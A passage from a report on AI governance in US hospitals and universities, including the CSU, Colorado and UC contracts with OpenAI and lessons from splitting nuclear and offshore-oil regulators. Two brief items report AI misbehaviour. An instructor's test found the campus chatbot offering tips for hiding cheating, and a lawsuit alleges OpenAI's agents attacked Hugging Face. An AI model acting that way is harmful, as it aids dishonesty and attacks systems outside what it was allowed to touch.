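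These figures are about two years old. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept its questions about AI in this year's questionnaire, but the federal analysis stops at 2024. The more recent surveys are weak evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of 120 health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. The market research firm that ran the survey evidently counted differently from the government, whose 2024 figure was already 71%. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) surveyed only about two dozen health system leaders. It found that 92% of their organisations tested outside companies' AI before using it, but only 44% had a dedicated place to do so. UPMC, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, also uses the report to promote its own platform for testing AI.

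By 2024, nearly one in three hospitals had built generative AI into their record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*. Becker's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that hospitals already using predictive AI were more likely to have done so, but that those with the strongest evaluation practices tended to move more cautiously. Thorough testing may have slowed these hospitals down, or cautious managers may have both tested more and bought less.

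### After the contract

Researchers have written far more about how AI boards should work than about what they decide. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found 19 governance frameworks in 19 publications, only six of them from primary studies. Published counts of boards' refusals, conditions and withdrawals are rare, so the evidence on what happens after a purchase comes mostly from interviews.

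*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 people who worked on AI in healthcare, including doctors, computer scientists and legal experts. Almost all of them knew that a model can get worse as patients, treatments or equipment change. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored none of its models, and that staff then decided to check each one at least once a year. A computer scientist described a hospital laboratory system that had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

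Suppose new laboratory equipment causes a sepsis warning tool to miss two more patients a month. A hospital that checks the tool once a year will take six months on average to find the fault, and the tool will miss 12 extra patients in that time. At a hospital that checks monthly, it will miss about one. Both hospitals could truthfully tell the national survey that they monitor their AI after launch, which may be why 79% of hospitals report some monitoring while the interviewees describe so little.

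Owens and colleagues argue that some of the neglect is useful to hospitals. A hospital that does not look for failures cannot easily be blamed for ignoring them, and its managers fear being "left behind" by rivals. Shared responsibility also makes it easier for everyone to assume that someone else is checking. In interviews, machine learning researchers said that monitoring was not their job, and others said that IT departments were too busy and doctors lacked the expertise. One interviewee recommended involving many groups in decisions partly because, if the decision turned out badly, "you can all share the blame together".

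The study's 21 participants cannot represent American hospitals. The researchers found them through personal contacts, academic websites and referrals, and all of them did some academic research. People at leading academic hospitals should have more monitoring to describe than people elsewhere, so the selection probably makes the picture too optimistic. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement likewise says that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring. Some health systems assign each model to a doctor, a data scientist and an IT specialist, so at least named people are responsible for it.

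Hospitals cannot count on manufacturers to monitor AI tools after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration included a plan for such monitoring. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI tools in use in radiology, the field where the agency has approved the most, lack robust monitoring.

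Hospitals also now get more AI without buying it separately. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system. Barchi expects much of hospitals' AI to come inside software they already have. A board that reviews tools only when the hospital buys them could miss a feature that arrives in an update. Duke requires staff to register every algorithm that affects patient care, which should catch more of these features if someone notices them.

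Hospitals do withdraw AI tools, and Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* collected examples from executives. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant meant to guide patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it sent them to urgent or emergency care when another kind of care would have suited them better. FMOL Health, in Louisiana, cancelled a billing tool before launch because it was much harder to introduce than FMOL had been told. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, stopped using a commercial tool for improving clinical records over security and privacy concerns.

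Only City of Hope gave protecting patients' data as its main reason. Baptist's assistant gave poor advice, but it was also unpopular, so the promoters of AI lost little when it ended. A popular tool that saves staff time but sometimes harms patients would be harder to withdraw. John Muir Health, in California, kept several pilots despite poor adoption or disappointing results, because the vendors were still improving them. Waiting may be sensible, but it also shows how a hospital can keep postponing a withdrawal.

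City of Hope replaced the commercial tool with one its own staff built, and may sell the new tool to other hospitals. If it does, its reviewers will be judging a product that earns the hospital money, and a critical report could drive away customers.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with CHAI in September 2025. The guidance does not separate promoting AI from policing it. It recommends that each hospital choose at least one person with technical expertise to lead the "implementation and use" of AI. The people who select and oversee AI tools need not form a separate team. This makes the advice practical for a small hospital, but it also lets a hospital give all of this work to the department that buys the software.

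The guidance is firmer on monitoring. Hospitals should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork, and should discuss who will do the monitoring before they sign a contract. They should also report AI-related safety events anonymously to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across hospitals. But reporting is voluntary, partly because the Joint Commission and CHAI worry that regulation could stifle innovation. A hospital that does little monitoring will also have few events to report.

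In 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a certification programme, also voluntary. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it. Inspectors look at governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, but do not certify individual tools. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The announcement describes Hackensack's training and monitoring but doesn't mention any tool it has refused or withdrawn.

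The certifiers also want hospitals to use more AI. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said that the certificate and CHAI's detailed guides would help "accelerate rapid and responsible adoption of AI in healthcare", according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Their advice may well make a hospital safer if it would otherwise have bought AI without any checks, but a hospital deciding whether to buy less AI would need to ask someone else.

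Doctors already hold morbidity and mortality meetings, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (September 2026) proposes that hospitals do the same for AI failures, with reviewers who are independent of the people who develop AI or deal with its vendors. The reviewers would report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee. They could assign repairs to clinical staff, computing staff or the vendor, and would have a set threshold for alerting the hospital's leaders or regulators.

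Hospitals already use separate committees to approve drugs and medical research, so separate reviews of AI tools would be familiar to them. These reviews would work with any board a hospital has, including one chaired by the chief information officer. In some cases American law would protect the reviews as confidential, which should help staff speak openly about mistakes but could also keep patients from learning why a tool failed.

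## University AI committees

Unlike hospital AI boards, which can usually stop the hospital from buying a tool, university AI committees mostly cannot stop anything, because the presidents, provosts and chancellors who set them up asked them for advice. Conflicts between promoting and policing AI therefore tend to happen outside the committee, between administrators who buy AI for the whole campus and professors who learn about it late.

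### Shared governance

American universities give professors a formal role in running the institution, an arrangement called shared governance. At the University of California (UC), the governing board has given the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, authority over admissions, teaching and degree requirements, but the Senate can only advise on budgets. A Senate workgroup explained these powers in a December 2025 report on AI. Barish (2026), who chairs the senate at the Riverside campus, asked committees there to review the report.

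A campus-wide chatbot licence could fall under either of these powers. An administrator can treat it as a software purchase, on which the Senate may comment. A professor may see it as a change to teaching, which the Senate should decide, because students can now have the university's chatbot write their essays.

Shared governance seems to separate the promotion of AI from its oversight only in part. Administrators usually buy the AI, and faculty senates have no duty to increase its use, but professors want some AI too, and the workgroup urged UC to invest in more computing power for AI research. The Senate had also made little use of its authority. The workgroup found that IT offices had led most of the university's response to AI and that the Senate's engagement had "generally been minimal", partly because it is hard to write policy about a technology that changes quickly.

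### Five charters

Administrators set up four of the five committees below, and a provost and a faculty senate jointly set up the fifth. None of them can block a purchase.

| University | Who set it up | Who chairs it | Can it refuse anything? | First task in its charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | The provost | The vice provost for AI and an associate dean | No | Define AI and set principles for its use |
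| UC Davis | The chancellor | The Academic Senate chair and a senior technology executive | No | Plan how to carry out an earlier council's recommendations |
| Colorado Boulder | The chancellor | The vice provost for academic technology and the interim head of IT | No | Advise on AI policies |
| San José State | The president | A dean and the vice president for research | Only projects that apply to its own programme | Choose and run AI projects |
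| UC Riverside | The provost and the senate chair | A history professor | No | Gather and assess existing guidance |

The provost's charge to the University of Washington's AI governance committee puts oversight first but includes some promotion. In the charge letter, on the university's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee* page, the provost makes "responsible engagement" the highest priority and asks for policies on privacy, academic integrity and human oversight. The provost also asks how to prepare students "to lead" as AI changes their fields. The vice provost for AI helped the provost consult people about the committee's membership and now co-chairs it.

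Suppose the Washington committee learns that an admissions office plans to score applicants' essays with AI. It can recommend a rule that a person must read every essay, which the provost can adopt, change or ignore. Meanwhile, the office can go ahead unless another rule forbids it. A committee that writes general advice rarely refuses a use of AI, sets conditions on it or withdraws approval, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether it puts promoting AI ahead of policing it.

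UC Davis' *AI Steering Committee for the Implementation and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* was responsible for both introducing AI and overseeing its use. Suggesting structures for continuing oversight was the fourth of its five tasks. Two of its four subcommittees planned how to introduce AI, a third designed a system for approving and monitoring AI tools, and the fourth worked out the cost. In its vision statement, the committee promised students free or cheap AI tools, along with safeguards for privacy, fairness and mental health. The committee has finished its work, so whether anyone at Davis can reject an AI tool depends on what the university does with the approval system the committee proposed.

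CU Boulder's AI Strategic Steering Committee advises on policy, recommends investments and ensures fair access to tools such as ChatGPT Edu, the university version of OpenAI's chatbot. It therefore helps to spread one company's product while advising on the rules for using it. According to its charge, the committee is not meant to override existing campus units or infringe faculty rights.

Promotion comes first most plainly at San José State University. The 2026–27 charge on its *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* page has the committee select up to six AI projects, each led by a member who is accountable for its progress and for the report on it. The four selection criteria are a committed sponsor, a feasible result within the year, accessible data and usefulness to other units, with no criterion for risk. Members may direct a project while serving on the subcommittee that handles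 standards. The charge calls this overlap "intended" because it lets the subcommittee spot obstacles early.

This is the argument that people learn to oversee AI by using it, and San José State has added some protection against the argument's weaknesses. The committee "does not write policy", which stays with the faculty senate, and the president chairs a separate taskforce on university-wide standards. Projects involving student records or human subjects still need the usual approvals, including from the research ethics board. Teams must also report failures as fully as successes, though the person who writes up a failure will often have directed the project.

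UC Riverside's joint council, which *UCR Joint Senate-Administrative Council on Artificial Intelligence (AI Council)* (2026) announced in February, gives the faculty the most influence of the five committees. It must be "Senate-led in terms of content", the senate's office supplies its staff, and it must make professors' views central when the university buys AI tools for academic use. Its chair, the historian Alejandra Dubcovsky, has less to gain from the launch of an AI tool than a head of IT would. Students are not members, though the council may consult them.

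Riverside also shows how thin faculty review can be. When Barish asked senate committees about the workgroup's report on AI, the research committee, the Graduate Council and the engineering college's committee had no comments. Three of the academic freedom committee's five members believed that AI had written the report and supported sending back an AI-written response. The medical school's committee did raise a concern that Riverside's agreement with Google could make it hard to switch suppliers later.

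### Sacramento State closes its committee

Sacramento State, a campus of California State University, set up an AI steering committee in autumn 2025, co-chaired by Jean-François Coget, the dean of the business college, and Mark Hendricks, the chief information officer. By May 2026 the co-chairs were advising the provost not to continue it. Their *Report on the Sac State AI Steering Committee* (Coget and Hendricks, 2026) is unusually frank about what went wrong.

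The committee's first charge was to write a five-year vision for AI, assess AI across the campus, coordinate training, support two or three pilots and help develop policy. Ideas for pilots included a chatbot for graduate business admissions, an AI "front door" for student services, and AI assistants for teaching large courses and cutting paperwork. Members came from 14 colleges, offices and representative bodies, including the Academic Senate and the student government.

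The committee then had an "early misalignment" with the Academic Senate. Coget and Hendricks don't describe the dispute, but the changes to the committee's charge suggest it was about who could make academic policy. Later drafts of the charge stated that the committee would not replace the Senate, the faculty union, the staff unions or the human resources office. The last draft limited it to advising and bringing people together.

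The committee produced little else that year. Coget and Hendricks list eight work products, but four are charges, three for the committee and one for a smaller task force in the business college. The admissions chatbot was still being planned, and the other pilots were only concepts. Professors wanted sample wording on AI for their course outlines, but the co-chairs concluded that this work needed dedicated staff.

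They recommend returning each job to the people who already had authority over it. The Senate and academic offices would handle classroom policy. The IT, security, procurement and legal offices would review tools. The colleges would run two or three pilots and report on each after 90 days. The provost and the chief information officer would keep a light coordinating role.

The committee's main problem was its lack of power. It had no budget, no staff of its own and no right to approve or refuse anything, so it made little progress on either of its jobs. If the dual mandate had been the problem, one would expect conflicts such as the co-chairs launching the chatbot over the privacy experts' objections. Coget and Hendricks report no such conflict, but they were the co-chairs, and it would have embarrassed them.

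The dual mandate may still have contributed. A committee that only ran pilots would have had less reason to clash with the Senate, and one that only reviewed tools might have fitted into the existing approval system. Asking one group for a vision, pilots and policy involved it in areas that other bodies already controlled.

Closing the committee may strengthen promotion more than oversight. The business college, whose dean co-chaired the committee, will keep developing its chatbot and has its own task force and a list of next steps. Oversight of tools returns to at least four offices, but Coget and Hendricks had also found that the campus lacked a clear process for evaluating and adopting AI, and it will still lack one unless one of those offices creates it. Supporters of separating promotion from oversight would welcome having the colleges run the pilots while central offices check the tools,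 though.

The committee also began too late to influence the largest AI decision affecting its campus. California State University had given every student and employee access to ChatGPT Edu months earlier.

### California State University's contract with OpenAI

In January 2025 California State University, which has about 470,000 students, signed an 18-month, $17 million contract with OpenAI without inviting other companies to bid. The February announcement surprised students and faculty, who had to work out for themselves how to use the chatbot ethically, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). Campus Technology's *California State University Launches Systemwide ChatGPT Edu Deployment* (2025) reported that a new board that included technology firms would guide the wider AI initiative.

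California State University, however, says it consulted IT leaders, a systemwide advisory committee on generative AI, and students, faculty and staff on every campus. Both accounts could be true, since a university can consult a committee and still surprise nearly everyone else.

Administrators seem to have hoped that a partnership with OpenAI would bring publicity. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes an internal planning document from December 2024, obtained by NPR, that called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". Ed Clark, the university system's chief information officer, said that the document showed a thoughtful choice of supplier and that OpenAI had offered the most cost-effective option. Neither publicity nor a good price is a reason to think the chatbot suits teaching.

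The contract came up for renewal in 2026, when the system faced $144 million in budget cuts. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* that more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni signed a petition against renewing it. In May the system renewed it anyway for three years at $13 million a year, which is about 15% more than before and roughly $24 a year for each student and employee.

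Clark told NPR that the advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had "unanimously recommended" renewal. Unanimity is hard to interpret without knowing how the members were chosen. If one person in five at the university opposed renewal, a random committee of ten would unanimously support it only about one time in nine. But members may have changed their minds after learning about price and security, and people on AI committees often like AI.

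Professors who support the contract say it protects students' data and helps those who cannot afford a paid chatbot, according to Local News Matters (2026). This resembles the argument that supplying approved tools draws people away from shadow AI. In a systemwide survey in autumn 2025, 84% of students said they used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those students used the university's version, and most used the free one. By September 2026, about 47% of students and staff had activated their university accounts, according to The Poly Post's *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (2026), though this does not mean they had stopped using the free version.

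Cal State's rules on AI came later than its licence. The Cal State Student Association complained in February 2026 that some professors encouraged AI while others punished any sign of it. When the system announced the licence's renewal in May, 15 months after the launch, its chief financial officer promised clear and consistent guidance, but a spokesperson had no details. Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that in October, San Diego State students were still calling for this.

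### Colorado's partial delay

In early February 2026, the University of Colorado announced a one-year deal for ChatGPT Edu, under a contract that had begun in January. The announcement, *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available*, mentions a committee that took part in the process. That month's minutes of the CU Faculty Council (2026), which represents professors on all four campuses, record complaints of minimal faculty input and no shared governance. Jed Brown, a computer science professor, said the chair of the Boulder campus's Faculty Assembly heard about the partnership the night before the announcement.

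Professors asked for the contract, objected to it and won two changes. OpenAI and the university amended the section on student data in March. The university also delayed students' access from 31 March to 14 August at the Faculty Council's request, according to Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026). Staff and faculty got access on 31 March.

In early March, the chair of the Boulder Faculty Assembly asked one of its committees to write guidelines on responsible use by 31 March, the day ChatGPT Edu became available. The Denver campus announced its AI advisory committee on 7 May, when employees already had the chatbot, according to CU Denver's *Announcing the Chancellor's AI Advisory Committee Members* (2026).

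An earlier review might have caught problems. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *BFA Special Assembly Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Jonathan Lack, who teaches cinema studies, tried the university's version with various prompts. It wrote whole assignments without objection and once offered tips for hiding evidence of cheating. He found no more protection against cheating than in the free version. This was one instructor's informal test, but a committee could have run a larger one in an afternoon and asked OpenAI for changes before the university signed.

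Brown also argued that the contract gives the university a reason to defend the chatbot. In Brown's reading, the university must cover some of OpenAI's legal costs and is liable for what students generate, so an investigation that blamed the chatbot for harm to a student could cost the university money. Joshua Nunziato, who teaches in the business school, said at the same meeting that critics were relying on thin evidence about bias and that the best models could give students something like a personal tutor.

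The Faculty Assembly and the Faculty Council had no duty to promote AI and no veto. Their objections led to the delay, which supports the case for separating promotion from oversight. But the university kept the contract and launched the product to everyone else on time, which shows the limit of oversight without legal power.

### What professors and surveys say

The American Association of University Professors, which campaigns for academic freedom and shared governance, published *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* in July 2025. The report draws on a survey of instructors around the country and suggests stronger governance oversight and more openness about how universities adopt AI, according to a summary by the teachers' union AFT (2026). The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) cites the report for the principle that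 the faculty who use AI tools should make the decisions about them.

Professors know best what a chatbot does to their courses, but these organisations represent professors, so one would expect them to want professors to have more power. The principle also recombines the jobs of promoting and policing AI. A lecturer who enjoys using AI to give feedback on essays would decide whether that use was safe, and the students, who bear most of the risk, would have no vote.

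Large surveys show more about what people think of AI than about who makes the decisions. More than 94,000 people answered the California State University survey, about one in six of those invited. About 65% of students and 59% of faculty doubted that AI was benefiting education overall, yet 64% of students said it had helped their own learning. The survey had no question about whether respondents agreed with the contract. Clark cited the positive answers as evidence of strong support, but critics could cite the doubts.

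Fewer than 7% of the 92,000 people invited to UC's 2025 survey responded. The group that ran it classed 89% of faculty as "AI-engaged advocates". The Senate workgroup rejected that label because someone can find AI useful in research and still worry about its effect on teaching. At Boulder, 82% of the faculty who sent comments before the April meeting had major concerns about the OpenAI contract, and 49% thought it was against the university's interest. People with complaints are more likely to send comments, so both shares may be lower among the faculty as a whole.

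### The University of California signs too

The University of California (UC) had more faculty representation in place than California State University when it made its own deal with OpenAI. UC's *New UC steering committee to guide use of artificial intelligence* lists the chair of the Academic Senate at the time as a co-chair of the committee and President James Milliken as its sponsor. Milliken wanted UC to be "at the forefront" of AI. Farzan's *CSU went all-in on AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 UC still had no single AI product for all its campuses and no mandatory rules.

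On 19 November UC announced a one-year, $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI. It covers ChatGPT Edu for all students and faculty, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Susannah Scott, who chairs the Senate's Academic Council, had written to Milliken with concerns on 30 October. She said the Senate learned of the final decision one hour before the announcement, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). She wrote that faculty hold differing views about the deal, but that the council was united in its concern about how UC had made the decision.

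The Senate had another reason to want a say. Three days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure its models before its agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July. A body with oversight duties might have asked for time to check whether the lawsuit mattered for a student chatbot, though UC could reasonably have decided that it didn't.

UC defends the agreement by saying that students and staff already use AI, and that the deal gives them access on terms UC negotiated, with protection for their data. It also says the deal will help students who cannot afford to pay, and that professors can still keep AI out of their courses. These are good reasons to buy a licence, but they do not explain why the Senate had only an hour's notice.

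The Riverside council's duty to give faculty a central voice in buying AI tools was of little use because the university system, rather than the campus, made the purchase. The council can still influence how Riverside uses the chatbot, and Scott wrote that "critical questions about campus deployments remain". The Senate will have another chance to influence the contract before it ends on 1 December 2027. California State University's renewal was twice as long as its first contract.

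## What happened when promotion and safety were split: nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation

No government has kept the promotion and oversight of AI in separate bodies for long enough to measure the result. Italy comes closest, but its AI law is little more than a year old, so the evidence comes from older industries. Several governments split the two jobs in nuclear power and offshore oil, and the US Congress made a milder change in aviation.

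Most of these reforms followed a disaster, which makes their effects hard to judge. The disaster usually also brought stricter rules, more money and closer attention from politicians, any of which could have improved safety. Disasters are also rare, so a decade without one is little evidence that a reform worked, just as a hospital's clean record is little evidence that its AI committee works. Gas leaks, fines and refused licences are better evidence because they happen more often.

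### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

By the early 1970s, promoting nuclear power had damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's reputation as a safety regulator. In 1956, its chairman had told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Detroit Edison's reactor, although the Commission had not finished reviewing the permit. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts this episode for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that promotes new energy technologies.

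A more damaging episode concerned emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. Small-scale tests gave worrying results, and the Commission tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it, according to the NRC's own history. At the time, the Commission's chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new kind of reactor, and utilities wanted licences faster.

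The Commission's staff was also overworked. In the 1960s the caseload for licensing and inspection grew sixfold while the staff grew by half, so each employee had about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Commission to study environmental effects much more thoroughly, which added about two years to pending cases.

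Critics of nuclear power wanted the Atomic Energy Commission split because they thought it favoured the industry. President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Promotion went to a new research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

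#### Four years with a split and no disaster

The NRC's first four years are the best American test of what a split does by itself, because no major accident had yet forced the agency to change. On 28 March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident led to a close examination of the new regulator.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. Shortly before the accident, the plant's main inspector had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

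NRC staff could also label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the agency's independent advisers asked for more study of possible accidents at Three Mile Island before the reactor went into commercial use. Staff called the issue generic, and the reactor received its licence two years later. Some US agencies have since reached a similar result with AI by changing a system's risk label, so that a safeguard still in the rules no longer applies to that system.

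Under the Atomic Energy Commission, commissioners with a duty to promote nuclear power could overrule the safety staff. The split removed that source of pressure by giving the NRC the final word on safety. However, the NRC took over the old regulatory staff's work and many of their habits. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island still found some of the promotional philosophy in key offices. GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), an audit of the agency's first five years, urged the commissioners to set measurable goals and take control of policy.

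After the accident, the NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and tightened operator training. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. No American commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since the accident. A combined agency might have taken the same steps under such public pressure, but it would have had to explain a licensing pause to an industry it was supposed to help grow.

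#### Slower licensing and the charge of over-caution

The drawbacks of the split are also hard to isolate. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised the construction of 133 reactors that utilities went on to complete. Only two of those it authorised later have entered commercial operation, according to the presidential order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which blames the NRC's aversion to risk.

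But utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before the accident, and construction costs had already begun to rise sharply. In the nine years after August 1980 the NRC gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. Cheap natural gas later undercut many of the reactors that companies planned in the 2000s.

Two reactors at Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, show how much slower the process became. The first received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating licence six years later. The second received its construction permit in May 1974 and its operating licence 13 years later, in August 1987. The Atomic Energy Commission issued both construction permits, so the longer wait reflects the new agency, the accident, new rules and the utilities' difficulties.

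Operators had a stronger complaint about how inspectors behaved. In 1994 a consulting firm found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing. Several utilities paid for that study, but a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most significant risks. In 1997 congressional auditors faulted the agency for the opposite problem, tolerating declining performance at some plants.

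In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. Two years later the agency introduced a system that graded problems by their importance to safety, and both the industry and a former leader of a prominent watchdog group praised it. A regulator whose only job was safety could therefore be both too strict about small problems and too lenient about large ones, and could correct some of this without taking on promotion again.

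### Japan after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and safety regulation in one ministry for much longer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, created in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2000 a whistleblower had told the ministry's predecessor that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records. Officials took two years to make the case public and passed the whistleblower's name to the company. In 2011 another utility, Chubu Electric, disclosed that agency officials had asked it to have people ask prepared questions at a 2007 public meeting about plutonium fuel.

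On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported that the disaster was man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency on 19 September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, and its five commissioners are legally independent. Many of its staff came from the agency it replaced. Tougher safety standards took effect in July 2013, and existing reactors had to meet them before restarting.

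The new authority has made decisions that seem unlikely to have come from the officials who arranged friendly questions. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after failures that included broken intruder detectors and an employee using a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The ban lasted until December 2023. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the second reactor at Tsuruga restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the new standards.

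The old agency was not always weak. After the falsified records became public, TEPCO had to shut all 17 of its reactors for inspections by April 2003. The new authority also had stricter rules to apply, and the public had just lived through a nuclear disaster. Courts and local governments kept some reactors closed too. The split therefore doesn't explain every reactor that stayed shut, but an agency under the economics ministry would have faced strong pressure to reopen more of them.

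The disruption was large. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, ran none between September 2013 and August 2015, and had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. The review of the third reactor at Tomari took 12 years, from July 2013 to July 2025, partly because the operator struggled to show that a nearby geological fault was inactive.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths from cold in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Most of those deaths resulted from closing reactors after the accident, which any regulator would probably have done for a time, but longer reviews add to the number.

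Japan has also given some power back to the economics ministry, which promotes nuclear energy. The law enforced by the safety authority used to limit reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible 20-year extension. A 2023 law moved the limit into legislation under the ministry and let operators exclude time that reactors spent shut down for safety reviews. The safety commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding had prompted it.

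### Britain and Norway divide offshore oil

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, killing 167 people. The Department of Energy both encouraged oil production and inspected the platforms for safety. In 1980 an official committee had recommended leaving safety with the department, but two trade unionists on the committee dissented because they wanted an independent inspectorate.

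Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the department's inspections of Piper Alpha superficial. He recommended in his November 1990 report that offshore safety move to the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects most British workplaces and has no duty to increase production. This happened in April 1991. Cullen also proposed a different kind of rule, requiring the operator of each platform to submit a safety case that identifies what could cause a major accident and shows how the operator will control the danger. Regulations that took effect in 1993 made safety cases mandatory.

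Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since, but its fixed platforms had none before 1988 either. The record on smaller events is mixed. Major and significant leaks of oil and gas rose from 61 in 2008–09 to 85 in 2009–10, almost two decades after the split, and the regulator told the industry to do better. An inspection programme that ended in 2007 had also found widespread maintenance problems on ageing platforms. The separate regulator was at least willing to publish bad news about the industry.

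Norway separated the management of oil resources from safety regulation without a recent disaster prompting the change. Its Petroleum Directorate, founded in 1972, had done both. On 1 January 2004 the government moved safety to a new Petroleum Safety Authority, and the Directorate kept resource management. The worst accident in Norwegian waters had been in 1980, when the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized and 123 people died.

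Norway also has figures from before and after the split, because it started measuring risk across the industry a few years earlier. Significant gas and oil leaks fell from roughly 40 a year in the early 2000s to about 10 in 2007, then rose to around 15 a year by the end of the decade. But in 2003 the industry had begun its own campaign to halve leaks, and the later rise suggests that the split did not have a large effect.

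The 2004 split may also have changed less than it seems to have. The Directorate's safety staff had long answered to a different ministry from the staff who managed oil resources. The split therefore made an existing separation more complete, so its effect would tend to be small even if separation works. The new authority could still be lenient. In 2019 Norway's national auditor found that the authority's inspections had limited influence on companies and that it did not always check whether they had fixed their problems.

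The American commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill found that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Unlike the United States, Britain and Norway had by then separated safety regulation from leasing. But European regulators also relied more on safety cases and similar rules, and Norwegian workers had stronger rights to stop dangerous work. The comparison therefore supports the European approach as a whole but doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

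### The Minerals Management Service in three parts

The United States broke up the Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon, although Carrigan doubts that its structure caused its failures. The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspects the drilling. Both bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary.

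The department also introduced new rules for well design, blowout preventers and safety management, and hired more inspectors. The government suspended deep-water exploration for several months in 2010, which changed the amount of drilling. Yearly counts of injuries, fires and spills reflect all these changes, so they cannot isolate the effect of a separate safety bureau.

Audits give a clearer view of the bureau itself. In February 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. More than five years after the spill, the bureau still relied on some procedures from before the spill.

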